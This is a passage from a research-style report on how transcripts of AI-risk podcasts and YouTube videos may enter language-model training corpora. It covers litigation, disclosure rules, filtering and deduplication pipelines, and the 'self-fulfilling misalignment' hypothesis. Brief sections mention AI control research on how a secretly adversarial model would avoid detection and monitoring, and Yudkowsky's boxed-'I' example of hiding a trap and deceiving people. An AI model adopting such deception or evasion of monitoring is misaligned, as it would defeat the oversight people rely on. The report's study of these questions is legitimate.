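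The real odds were probably at or above the upper end of the range, because a team looking for conversational English would have skipped most of YouTube. Music, gaming footage without commentary, silent clips and videos in other languages make up a large part of the site. Employees had discussed transcribing podcasts, and long interviews give a lot of text per download. Popular channels would have been an easy place to start, and some of them had covered AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2015 TED talk on machine superintelligence had millions of views, and Lex Fridman had been posting long interviews with AI researchers since 2018.

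The collection probably contains some discussion of AI risk, but this is an inference from how such a collection would be made. No source has named an AI-risk video in it. The amount would be small. Even a thousand hours, which is a generous guess, would be 0.1% of the collection.

As with the Pile, the date limits which AI-risk podcasts and videos the collection could include. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, so the transcripts used for GPT-4 mostly predate ChatGPT and the public argument about AI risk that followed. OpenAI may have reused the transcripts for later models, or transcribed newer videos, but no comparable report covers those models.

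An outsider cannot determine by questioning GPT-4 whether OpenAI transcribed a particular interview to train it. If GPT-4 could recite part of the interview, it might have learned the passage from the podcast's website, a blog that quoted it, or captions that somebody else had downloaded. If it could not, that would show little, because models memorise only a small part of their training text and are less likely to memorise text that occurs once. Comparing transcription errors is more promising in principle. If GPT-4 repeated a mistake found only in Whisper's version, that would suggest it had trained on a Whisper transcript, but not necessarily one made by OpenAI, because OpenAI released Whisper to everyone and others have published its output.

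### YouTube's terms and the creators' permission

OpenAI's reported collection raises separate questions about YouTube's terms, which are a contract, and about copyright, which usually belongs to the person who made the video. The terms forbid using videos "independent" of YouTube's service or collecting them by automated means such as "robots, botnets or scrapers". Downloading requires permission from YouTube and, where applicable, the rights holders.

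Two days before the newspaper's report, Bloomberg published an interview that asked Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, about Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Mohan said that YouTube's terms do not allow people to download "transcripts or video bits" and that doing so is "a clear violation". The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by Ted Entertainment, a company that makes YouTube shows, quotes the passage. His mention of transcripts means that YouTube objects to taking the words alone as well as to copying the pictures. In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told The Wall Street Journal that she was "not sure" whether Sora had been trained on YouTube videos.

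Different terms apply to Google's own use of YouTube videos. People who upload videos give YouTube a licence for certain uses, and Google says that its agreements with creators cover training. Geoffrey Lottenberg, an intellectual property lawyer, told The New York Times that Google's language on transcripts was vague, and that it was open to interpretation whether Google could use them for a new commercial service such as a chatbot. In June 2025 CNBC reported that Google was training Gemini and its video generator Veo 3 on YouTube videos. YouTube replied that Google uses only part of the library and honours its agreements.

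In December 2024, YouTube added a setting that gives creators some control over whether other companies train AI models on their videos. It is off by default. A creator can allow all third parties or only particular AI companies, OpenAI among them, provided that any other rights holders agree. The setting does not lift YouTube's ban on scraping, and it does not affect Google's own training or transcripts that a developer made earlier. An AI-safety channel can turn the setting on if it wants models to learn from its videos, or leave it off if it worries about self-fulfilling misalignment, but either way it has to trust developers to comply.

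### Where the lawsuits stand

David Millette, a YouTube creator from Massachusetts, sued OpenAI on 2 August 2024. In his *Class Action Complaint* (Millette, 2024), he alleges that OpenAI transcribed his videos to train its software, and he seeks to represent other creators. His suit is the one that most closely matches the newspaper's report.

Millette at first relied on state law, including a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. OpenAI called this a "carbon copy" of claims that courts had already thrown out (Law360, *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*). He later added a federal copyright claim and a second plaintiff, Ruslana Petryazhna. The plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to dismiss the state claims (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Millette plaintiffs don't oppose dismissal of their state law claims v. OpenAI*, 2025), and only the copyright claim remains. Millette also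 sued Google and Nvidia but has dropped both cases. He sued Nvidia over its video model Cosmos just after the news site 404 Media investigated how the company collected its data (Cole, *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*, 2024).

In April 2025 a panel of federal judges moved Millette's case against OpenAI to New York and joined it with 11 others, most of them from authors and news publishers. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) describes his case as "the most unique of these actions", since only he sued over transcripts of YouTube videos. The panel also noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had already handed over petabytes of training data. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and 9 billion words of plain text take up only about 50 gigabytes. If the YouTube transcripts are among this data, the plaintiffs' lawyers could in principle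 search them for a given interview, which nobody else outside OpenAI can do. Such material normally stays confidential unless it comes out in court.

The New York cases are close to a decision on fair use. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Millette's case was still on Stein's list at the end of August. The central arguments concern books and news articles, but a ruling that training on those is fair use would make a claim over transcripts much harder to win.

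Other creators have tried to avoid the fair-use question by suing under Section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits breaking through technical barriers that control access to a work. They can do this without having registered a copyright, which most YouTubers never do. Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, and two golf channels sued OpenAI on this basis in April 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Updated master chart of copyright, DMCA and other claims* (2026) lists seven such suits that Ted Entertainment had brought by then, against OpenAI, Nvidia, Snap, Meta, ByteDance, Apple and Amazon.

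The plaintiffs say OpenAI got around five of YouTube's protections, including a scrambled code that a player must solve before it receives a video, and limits on how much one internet address can download. OpenAI replies that anyone can watch the videos, so nothing controls access to them. It also argues that the protections only prevent copying, which this part of the law does not cover, and that the plaintiffs have not shown that the protections were in place at the time. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026) sets out both positions. The court has scheduled a hearing for 17 December 2026.

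Creators and record companies have won most of the early rulings in similar cases. Judges allowed claims to proceed against Udio, a music generator, in April and against Snap in August. In October one judge refused to dismiss the suit against ByteDance and another ruled that Apple must face its suit, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Runway AI, which makes a video generator, lost a motion to dismiss in New York. The judges decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. According to Whitford's *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* (2026), an appeal that could settle whether such claims can be used against scraping at all was still undecided when the Udio ruling came out.

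The lawsuits over video generators have little direct connection to the text used to train language models. The complaint against OpenAI concerns pictures and sound for Sora, and it would apply equally to a channel with no speech. But a win for the plaintiffs would make bulk downloading from YouTube riskier for any purpose, including to get audio for Whisper to transcribe.

The creators also have trouble proving that a company used their videos. Ted Entertainment searched published video datasets and found, for example, 285 videos from its H3 Podcast Highlights channel in the HD-VILA-100M dataset. Such a match helps the creators only if the developer used that dataset. Amazon has asked a court to dismiss the case against it, arguing that the allegations are "entirely speculative" because the creators have not linked the company to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers'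 DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

### What developers have to disclose

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers use a European Commission template to report whether the data include text, images, audio or video, and give a broad range for the amount of each. They must name the large public datasets they used. For material they scraped themselves, large companies must list the top 10% of web domains by volume. A company that took a million hours from YouTube would presumably have to list youtube.com, but it would not have to list channels or videos. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, so a summary for GPT-4 is not yet due and may never appear if OpenAI withdraws the model first.

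California's law on training-data transparency, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, the types and approximate number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted or licensed material. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. Because the summary only has to be high-level, developers have a lot of latitude in how much detail they give.

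Developers tend to describe their audio and video training data in very general terms. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, lists publicly available audio, including speech, and video among the pretraining data, but names no particular shows. A podcaster can learn from such a description that the model trained on recorded speech, but not whether the data included their own interviews or whether the developer transcribed them.

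## AXRP and the 80,000 Hours Podcast: transcripts published as web pages

OpenAI reportedly had to transcribe YouTube videos before it could train on them, but two podcasts from inside the AI-safety field already publish transcripts of their interviews as web pages. On AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), researchers discuss their papers. The 80,000 Hours Podcast, from a British non-profit that gives career advice, used to cover a wide range of subjects and now concentrates on AI.

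### How the shows make their transcripts

Daniel Filan launched AXRP in December 2020, while he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. His first three guests came from the same centre, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). He now works on risk assessment at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (METR's *Daniel Filan*). In AXRP's *Supporting the podcast*, he says the audience is small enough that one listener's feedback is really informative.

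AXRP's website, where Filan posts the transcripts, lists 58 interviews and four announcements. All the interviews are about AI or the theory behind AI safety. The newest, from February 2026, is numbered only 49 because some episodes have fractional numbers such as 38.5.

Filan at first prepared the transcripts himself, and Amber Dawn Ace has helped since August 2022. The editing is light, and in AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace still begins an answer with "Yeah, I guess there are basically two things it does". Headings divide the conversation into topics, and every turn starts with the speaker's full name, so a model trained on one of these pages can distinguish the host from the guest, which it often cannot do with captions or Whisper's output. A human editor who knows the field is also less likely to leave "corrigibility" misspelt.

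The 80,000 Hours Podcast is older and much larger than AXRP. Rob Wiblin has been its main host since the first episode in June 2017, and Luisa Rodriguez and Zershaaneh Qureshi have since joined him. Podfriend's *80,000 Hours Podcast* lists 338 episodes, usually two to four hours long. A podcast directory's page, *80,000 Hours Podcast*, reproduces show notes from August 2024 that credit Katy Moore with the transcriptions.

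*New 80,000 Hours feature* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2023) reports that by April 2023 all 146 episodes in the podcast's back catalogue had transcripts, and that the episodes totalled more than 300 hours. The post was an April Fools' joke offering computer-read audio versions of the transcripts, but the figures are plausible, since they imply a little over two hours per episode.

It is less clear how many of the 338 episodes concern AI. In late 2025 the podcast team expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI "for the foreseeable future", according to *Changes to the 80k podcast*. The share used to be smaller. Of the nine episodes numbered 187 to 194, from mid-2024, four have titles about AI, while others deal with climate change, nuclear war and space settlement. If between a quarter and a half of all episodes were about AI, that would be roughly 85 to 170 episodes.

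### Licences, crawler rules and exclusion markers

Neither show appears to offer its transcripts under an open licence. The AXRP website's home and about pages state no licence, so ordinary copyright applies. 80,000 Hours' *Terms of use*, last updated in March 2025, allow only personal, non-commercial use and forbid visitors to distribute, modify or translate the site's content. A dataset builder who machine-translated an interview from the site, as the Dutch GPT-NL project did with YouTube transcripts, would break these terms. The builders of the Common Pile accept only open licences and would have to leave out both sites, but most builders who work from Common Crawl don't check licences.

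The terms do not mention crawlers or AI training. Site owners who want to keep crawlers away usually use robots.txt, a public file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid. The research group Epoch AI uses this file to ask all crawlers to skip its page of sample problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, presumably because a model trained on the problems would get a misleading score. AXRP or 80,000 Hours could do the same for their transcript pages.

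*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that creators often lack the technical knowledge or the control over their websites to use robots.txt, and that it has limited effect on crawlers that ignore it. Blocking crawlers at the network level, before they reach the site, protects content better, though it has limits too and few sites do it. Neither method protects text that Common Crawl has already archived, which could include just over five years of AXRP transcripts.

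Authors can also add a canary string to the text, a long random code that developers can use to identify the document and leave it out of their training data. AI researchers add these codes to test questions and to some collections of text about misaligned AI. Unlike robots.txt, the code is part of the text, so it can stay with a copy on another website. But it works only if developers search for it and nobody removes it when copying or cleaning the text.

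AXRP's home and about pages contain no canary string or other request to AI developers. Filan also offers the transcripts through an RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new posts, which makes them easy to collect. Keeping models away from the text might even work against the shows' purpose, because 80,000 Hours wants to inform people whose decisions affect AI, and some of them will take their questions to a chatbot.

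### One transcript page in a crawl pipeline

Episode 24 of AXRP, from 2023, is an interview with Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The episode lasts two hours and eight minutes, so at 12,000 tokens an hour the transcript has about 25,700 tokens.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, describe a pipeline that such a page might go through. They cleaned and deduplicated 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, which left 200 billion tokens. They then labelled every page by topic and format, so readers can track what happens to transcripts.

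A crawler first has to find the transcript page by following links and save its code, and each Common Crawl crawl covers only part of the web. Software then extracts the readable text. Wettig and colleagues used text extracted with Resiliparse, which is designed to keep the main content and drop menus and other clutter. AXRP's speaker names and headings are ordinary text, so they should survive extraction.

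Many pipelines next use a small classifier to estimate each page's language and discard pages that don't score high enough as English. A transcript of a two-hour English conversation should pass easily. Rule-based filters then check for signs of junk, such as unusual word lengths or heavy repetition. Speakers' names repeat at the start of each turn, but the answers are long, so the names make up only a small part of the text.

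Wettig and colleagues removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text the software has already processed. If the record already contains a passage, the software can discard the new copy. It may keep whichever version it processes first, the AXRP page or a copy from another site. The rules and the duplicate removal together removed 88% of the tokens.

A quality filter then scores the remaining pages. Wettig and colleagues tried two widely used filters, and with each they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens (15%). The first, FineWeb-Edu, uses a classifier that imitates a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. The second, DCLM-fasttext, scores pages higher if they resemble a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4.

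Wettig and colleagues' "Audio Transcript" format covers podcasts, lectures, speeches, court hearings, film scripts and newspaper interviews. The table gives its share of the text before and after filtering, and the shares of some other categories relevant to AI-risk material. For the last column, instead of filtering for quality, they chose the mix of topics, and separately the mix of formats, that they predicted would score best on two standard tests, MMLU and HellaSwag.

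| Category | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext | Mix chosen for test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format: audio transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
| Format: essays and other non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Topic: politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 9.1% |

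The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps about 10% of transcript text and the DCLM-fasttext filter keeps about 31%, compared with an average of 15% for all text. DCLM-fasttext may keep more transcript text because it resembles the conversations in the filter's reference collection. The filter also raises the share of question-and-answer forums and comment sections, which fits that explanation.

The Leike interview probably has better odds than the average transcript because of its subject. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent, so the two effects can be multiplied for a rough estimate. If the page counts as science and technology, its chance of getting through FineWeb-Edu is

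15% × (15.8 ÷ 4.1) × (1.7 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 39%.

The same calculation gives about 63% for DCLM-fasttext. A developer training a larger model would need more text and might keep a larger share of the pages, which would raise both figures. An academic paper on the same subject would be more likely to pass the FineWeb-Edu filter, which more than triples the share of academic writing.

A developer who followed the mix in the last column would discard nearly all transcripts. In a 30-billion-token training set, transcripts of every kind would fall from about 750 million tokens to 30 million. Developers have an incentive to rebalance text this way, because adjusting topics and formats together raised the average score of models trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection from 54.2% to 56.2%. The two tests measure factual knowledge and common sense, and conversation apparently contributes little to either.

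Long transcripts can also exceed what a classifier or language model processes at once. The classifier that Wettig and colleagues used to label pages can take in 8,192 tokens, or about the first 40 minutes of the Leike interview. Their models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the interview would reach a model as about 13 pieces, each covering ten minutes of talk. A piece from the middle would not include the introduction. It might start with Leike describing how a model could cheat and leave out Filan asking him, several minutes earlier, to suppose that it wanted to. This is less of a problem now that developers often train on longer sequences, at least towards the end of training.

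### Whether the two sites are in a corpus

The most direct evidence would be finding the sites in an open corpus. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses it has captured, which can show whether a page was available to dataset builders. Wettig and colleagues released their labelled corpus, so anyone can search its text for a sentence from AXRP. A match would confirm that AXRP is in that corpus, but a failed search would be little evidence about other corpora, because each builder takes different parts of the crawl and filters them differently.

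Without such a match, the evidence for both shows is indirect. The pages are public, in English and well formatted, and many other sites link to them, so at least one large corpus very likely contains some of them. The chance that a particular model was trained on a particular episode is closer to even, as calculated above.

People building a corpus would probably not notice the AXRP site. Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 website names with more than 1,000 documents each in their 200 billion tokens, and another 14.7 million with fewer. Even the Common Pile's builders checked only the thousand largest domains by hand, and AXRP's website, which lists 62 posts, is probably too small to be among them.

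### How copies multiply

Filan also posts AXRP episodes on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI-safety researchers use, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. The posts are long enough to be whole transcripts. For example, LessWrong's *AXRP* page lists a reading time of 107 minutes for the episode with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. GreaterWrong, an independent site, mirrors LessWrong's posts. The same interview can therefore be at four web addresses, not counting copies made by people outside the field.

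Software that removes near-duplicates should catch most of these. The LessWrong post with Shlegeris and Greenblatt takes nearly two hours to read, so its ten comments hardly change the text. Short posts are harder to catch. Filan's *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* is about 85 words long on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where 80,000 Hours also posts. The LessWrong version has about 40 more words and a different set of comments. These differences bring the overlap below the 80% that the Common Pile's filter required, so the filter would keep both versions.

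Two copies of the same transcript may not match exactly if one contains soft hyphens, which are invisible characters that mark where a browser may break a line. GreaterWrong's list of AXRP posts has them in words such as "governance". If the transcripts have them too, and the pipeline does not remove them, software that compares words exactly will treat "governance" with and without a soft hyphen as different words. This would mostly affect longer words, which are common in transcripts about technical research.

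A second transcription of the same audio will usually survive as well. transcript.lol's *AXRP Transcript on Youtube* offers versions of the interviews with Leike and with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, made from the show's YouTube videos. Suppose that such a version differs from Filan's in one word out of 20, at random, and that a filter compares sequences of five words. A sequence then matches with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the two texts share

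0.77 ÷ (2 − 0.77) ≈ 63%

of their distinct sequences. That is well under 80%. The versions would have to agree on nearly 98% of words for the filter to remove one of them, and light editing alone can change more than that.

Duplicates can also build up across snapshots of Common Crawl, which corpus builders often combine. If a builder removes duplicates only within each snapshot, a page that appears in 20 snapshots goes into the corpus 20 times. An obscure transcript that stays online for years could then have more weight than a widely read news article that its publisher soon moved behind a paywall.

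EA Forum posts are also copied to other addresses. The forum has a second address, labelled the EA Forum Bot Site, and at least two independent sites mirror its posts. Episodes of the 80,000 Hours Podcast appear on the forum as a long series. When a post contains only highlights, a near-duplicate filter finds little overlap with the much longer transcript, so a model may be trained on the highlights twice and the rest of the conversation once. 80,000 Hours also re-releases some interviews in a separate feed of selected AI episodes. The web transcript stays at one address, but a developer who transcribed both feeds would have the same conversation twice.

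Filan's description of *AXRP* for podcast apps is probably the text that spreads furthest. In it, he defines an existential catastrophe as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". Libsyn, Apple Podcasts and Podfriend all carry the description, each surrounded by different text. A filter that compares whole pages would keep all the copies, but one that compares paragraphs could remove the repeats.

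All this makes it hard for a podcaster to withdraw a transcript. If Filan blocked crawlers from his site, the forum posts and mirrors would remain available. He could ask LessWrong to do the same, but he has no control over a stranger's transcription.

### What the guests and hosts talk about

For the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, it matters whether a conversation about AI risk describes AI systems turning against people. Judging by their titles, around three-quarters of AXRP's 58 interviews explain technical research, about ten deal with law, politics or society, and three are mainly about forecasting. Only three titles contain "scheming", "sabotage" or "misalignment". Titles are a crude guide, since a conversation about how to inspect a neural network may well also cover what a deceptive one would look like.

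Filan tends to start by asking what terms mean. His 2021 interview with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, begins with a section headed "How AI may pose an existential threat", which Filan opens with a common definition of existential risk as something that would incapacitate humanity and limit what it could become (AXRP, 2021). He introduced his interview with David Rein of METR, about the length of tasks that AI models can complete, by asking what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have "a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes". A model trained on that transcript would mostly learn how researchers measure AI systems.

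Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, talks with Filan about prediction. She says her group studies whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and whether humanity faces a large risk of extinction. She presents these as open questions, while an essay or film on the subject would be more likely to give an answer.

Some of the dangers discussed come from people using obedient AI. In 2025 Tom Davidson talked to Filan about how a small group might use AI to seize power over a large country and keep it permanently. Filan contrasts this with the more common worry about misalignment. In Davidson's scenario the AI systems could be doing exactly what the plotters tell them, so training on the transcript would do little to make a model associate AI with betraying its users.

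The 80,000 Hours Podcast spends more time on how AI might change society. Wiblin's March 2025 interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill covered three types of intelligence explosion, space governance, concentration of power and rights for digital beings (80,000 Hours). MacAskill argued that people should aim for a flourishing future as well as avoid extinction. Nearly all of this is prediction, but much of it is about what people and governments will do. Other episodes cover misaligned AI, and Tice and colleagues used some of the show's transcripts to write test questions for their experiments.

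Some listeners complained in late 2025 that the 80,000 Hours Podcast had become repetitive. In the comments on *Changes to the 80k podcast*, one wrote that much non-technical talk about AI goes over the same questions with little progress. Another suggested inviting more sceptics of current AI methods, such as the researchers Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton. A member of the team replied that they had begun to worry about the show being too narrow. For training data, this repetition may matter more than copied pages, because ten guests who make the same argument in their own words produce ten distinct documents that no duplicate filter will remove.

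The AXRP interview with Shlegeris and Greenblatt is closer to what the hypothesis is about. It covers AI control, a field that looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is secretly working against its developers. Researchers in this field have to think through how such a system would avoid detection. Their work produces detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Tice and colleagues see a possible case for filtering out this discussion, because a model could use it to work out when somebody is watching. A developer who wanted to do that would have to search for the content itself, since blocking AXRP's web address would leave the copies on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

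## The Dwarkesh Podcast and the Lex Fridman Podcast

AXRP and the 80,000 Hours Podcast come from the AI-safety field. The Dwarkesh Podcast and the Lex Fridman Podcast reach far more people and cover AI risk alongside history, politics, biology and many other subjects. Their guests include the heads of AI companies, people who expect AI to kill everyone, and people who find that idea absurd.

A large audience can indirectly put more of a show's words into a training corpus. An hour of talk comes to about 12,000 tokens however many people hear it, but listeners quote, summarise and re-transcribe popular interviews, and each new version gives the words another chance of reaching a corpus.

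### The Dwarkesh Podcast

Dwarkesh Patel started his show in mid-2020 as The Lunar Society, while he was a student at the University of Texas at Austin. His early guests were mostly academics and authors, according to American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*. He turned towards AI after ChatGPT's release, and the show is now one of the most popular technology podcasts in the world. Patel has recorded more than 100 conversations, some of them over seven hours long.

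Patel says in *AMA* that his most popular guest by far is the historian Sarah Payne, followed by David Reich, who studies ancient DNA. He jokes that, judged by viewing time, he hosts "the Sarah Payne Podcast where I occasionally talk about AI". Nobody seems to have counted the episodes that deal with AI risk. His book of AI interviews draws on about 18 guests, which suggests a minimum for the number of episodes about AI in general, though not all of those guests talk mainly about danger.

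Patel's website has full transcripts with speaker names and timestamps. Even his interview with the economist Tyler Cowen about talent, from before the show turned to AI, has a transcript, though Patel may have added it later. Tice and colleagues used ten of the show's transcripts to write test questions for their experiments.

The transcripts can also change after publication. In an older version of another Cowen interview, Patel remarks that Cowen's book is fun to read, Cowen says "Oh, good", and Patel carries on. In the version Patel published later, his two remarks are one sentence and Cowen's interjection is gone. Ignoring names and timestamps, the two versions of this opening share 9 of 41 distinct five-word sequences, or 22%. If the rest was edited as heavily, a near-duplicate filter would keep both versions.

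### The Scaling Era

The book *The Scaling Era* (Patel and Leech, 2025) collects excerpts from the interviews in eight chapters, arranged by theme. The digital edition came out in March 2025 and the printed one in October. According to its publisher, Stripe Press (2025), the book adds more than 170 definitions and illustrations, and previously unpublished interviews with the researcher Ajeya Cotra and with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

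The book's excerpts are only lightly cleaned up, and American Affairs notes that many sentences still run on, break off and start again. The book changes the context more than the wording. In a podcast transcript, Patel's objection comes right after the claim it answers, while the book can follow a claim with a passage from another guest who never heard it. The speakers' biographies are in an appendix, so a model given only part of the book may get a name and an opinion but nothing about who the person is.

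The last chapter collects predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people in every area, will arrive. The predictions range from 2025 to 2040. Arena Magazine points out a footnote warning that each guest defines AGI differently. A corpus pipeline that separates footnotes from the main text could keep the dates but lose that warning.

At an assumed 300 words a page, the 248-page book has about 74,000 words, or 99,000 tokens. A hundred transcripts of 12,000 words each would come to 1.6 million tokens, so the book repeats at most around 6% of the podcast. The book is also harder to collect than a web page, because a developer would need a copy. There is no public evidence that any developer has trained on it.

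### The Lex Fridman Podcast

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, has been interviewing AI researchers since 2018. A podcast directory listed 497 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast in May 2026. Around the start of 2021, he interviewed an engineer from the transcription company Rev in the episode *Dan Kokotov*. In that episode, he said he planned to add captions and transcripts to some past and future episodes because many listeners had asked for them.

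Lex Fridman's website now has transcripts of recent episodes of his podcast, linked from the show notes. His interview with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has downloadable captions and transcripts in several languages.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already transcribed much of the Lex Fridman Podcast on his own. On his site, *Lexicap*, he describes downloading the audio from YouTube and running it through the large version of Whisper. The job needed only three free programs. The site covers 319 of the first 325 episodes and offers all the captions as a single file, so a dataset builder could add years of interviews to a corpus with one download, without visiting Fridman's site.

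These captions have no speaker labels. Karpathy's site also has a second transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Kokotov, which was made with a smaller Whisper model and misspells Kokotov's name as "Dan Gokodov".

About 50 of the 319 titles mention AI or AGI by name. Only five refer to superintelligence, existential risk or the long-term future of AI, including interviews with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Counting by title misses a lot of AI content. For example, neither of the two interviews with Yann LeCun on the list has "AI" in its title. The list also ends before the public argument about AI risk that followed ChatGPT.

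### Eliezer Yudkowsky on both shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In late March 2023 he called in Time magazine for a halt to large AI training runs, and within days he had talked to both hosts.

Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky appeared on 30 March and later passed 1.8 million views, according to Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). Glasp and Summify both offer machine-written summaries of videos. Summify's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* reduces the conversation to a few flat statements, including that superintelligence poses an existential threat and that "we only get one try" at alignment. It also includes Yudkowsky's point that weak AI systems may not help to align strong ones, because the strong ones could be fundamentally different and might deceive people. The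 headline summary doesn't attribute these claims to anyone and leaves out Fridman's side of the conversation, so a model trained on such a page gets Yudkowsky's conclusions stated as facts.

Patel recorded his interview with Yudkowsky the day after the Time article was published. It lasts about four hours, or 48,000 tokens, and Patel argues back throughout. In the show notes for *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he directs listeners to more than an hour of debate about "the main reasons I still think doom is unlikely", and writes that Yudkowsky explained to him why he was wrong. Patel published a transcript, which at least one podcast directory reproduces.

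One of their disagreements was about what models learn from text. Patel suggested that a model trained on human writing would start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character does not become that character. He argued that a system that predicts everyone on the internet has to switch between people very quickly, and that the mind doing the predicting could be quite alien. Patel answered that a child who is told to be nice usually becomes nice. He added that training should favour a system that is what it seems, because pretending takes extra machinery.

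Self-fulfilling misalignment is more plausible on Patel's view. If models tend to become what they imitate, training them on stories about treacherous AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than Patel, but his view gives less reason to worry about training on transcripts of pessimists. If he is right, stories about treacherous AI mainly add to the roles a model can play, and its own goals come from elsewhere, so removing the stories would help much less.

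Patel also argued that very intelligent people often just do the job they are given, as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did when he ran the American atomic bomb laboratory. Yudkowsky said this showed a lack of options rather than a lack of ambition. Nobody had offered Oppenheimer control of the world, but a powerful AI might be able to take it.

The two also disagreed about whether AI could solve alignment. Patel thought checking a proposed solution should be easier than inventing one. Yudkowsky accepted this for most fields, where people can test an answer or know what a good one looks like. But he said that with a superintelligence, a proposal could pass every check and still kill everyone who relied on it.

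### One passage with and without speaker labels

Yudkowsky supported this by saying the field had largely failed to make progress for 20 years. He mentioned his long disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and Patel objected. The table shows the start of the exchange in two forms and omits a sentence in which Yudkowsky says people cannot work out who is right.

| Version | Text |
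|---|---|
| With speaker labels | *Eliezer Yudkowsky:* I say stuff. Paul Christiano says stuff. People argue about it. … *Dwarkesh Patel:* But it is precisely because the field is at such an early stage … |
| Without speaker labels | I say stuff. Paul Christiano says stuff. People argue about it. … But it is precisely because the field is at such an early stage … |

In the second version, "I" could be anyone except Christiano. The passage also reads as if one person complains about the field and then excuses it. Yudkowsky then replies that the field will always be at an early stage compared with a superintelligence that can kill people. Without speaker labels, the same person seems to change his mind again.

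If the text so far doesn't settle who is talking, a model's best prediction of the next word is an average over the possible speakers:

P(word) = P(Yudkowsky is talking) × P(word if Yudkowsky) + P(Patel is talking) × P(word if Patel).

Suppose Yudkowsky would begin his next sentence with "But" 5% of the time, and Patel would begin a reply with it 25% of the time. After the label "Dwarkesh Patel", the model should give "But" a probability of 25%. Without the label, if both speakers are equally likely, the probability should be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. Training adjusts the model to make the word that came next more likely. Labels allow this adjustment to connect the objection to Patel's name, while without them the model mostly learns that "but" tends to accompany complaints about this field.

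A model can learn from the labelled text that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree, that Yudkowsky doubts debate will settle it, and that Patel is more hopeful. It can learn the same arguments from the unlabelled text, but it can't as easily learn who holds them. Earlier in the interview, Yudkowsky told Patel that a model learns to pick up "the cues of what sort of person is talking"; a speaker label is about as clear as such a cue can be.

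Other clues can partly replace it. A few turns later Patel refers to "Christiano and Yudkowsky", which suggests who "I" was, but a model that predicts from left to right cannot use this to predict the earlier words. Patel also introduces his guest by name at the start, but that is an hour and a quarter earlier, or about 15,000 tokens, and may not be in the same piece of training text.

Losing the labels would matter more for something Yudkowsky said a few minutes earlier. He imagined that the rest of humanity had been "keeping me locked in a box", and explained how he might have secretly struck a deal with a future superintelligence. "I could have blindsided you so hard", he told Patel. He was using himself as an example of how a clever human could hide a trap in an alignment proposal. But in a conversation about AI, an "I" locked in a box sounds like an AI. A model that reads the passage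 without labels could take it as a machine telling people how it would have deceived them. Under the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, training on that kind of text could make a model more likely to be misaligned.

### Yann LeCun with Fridman

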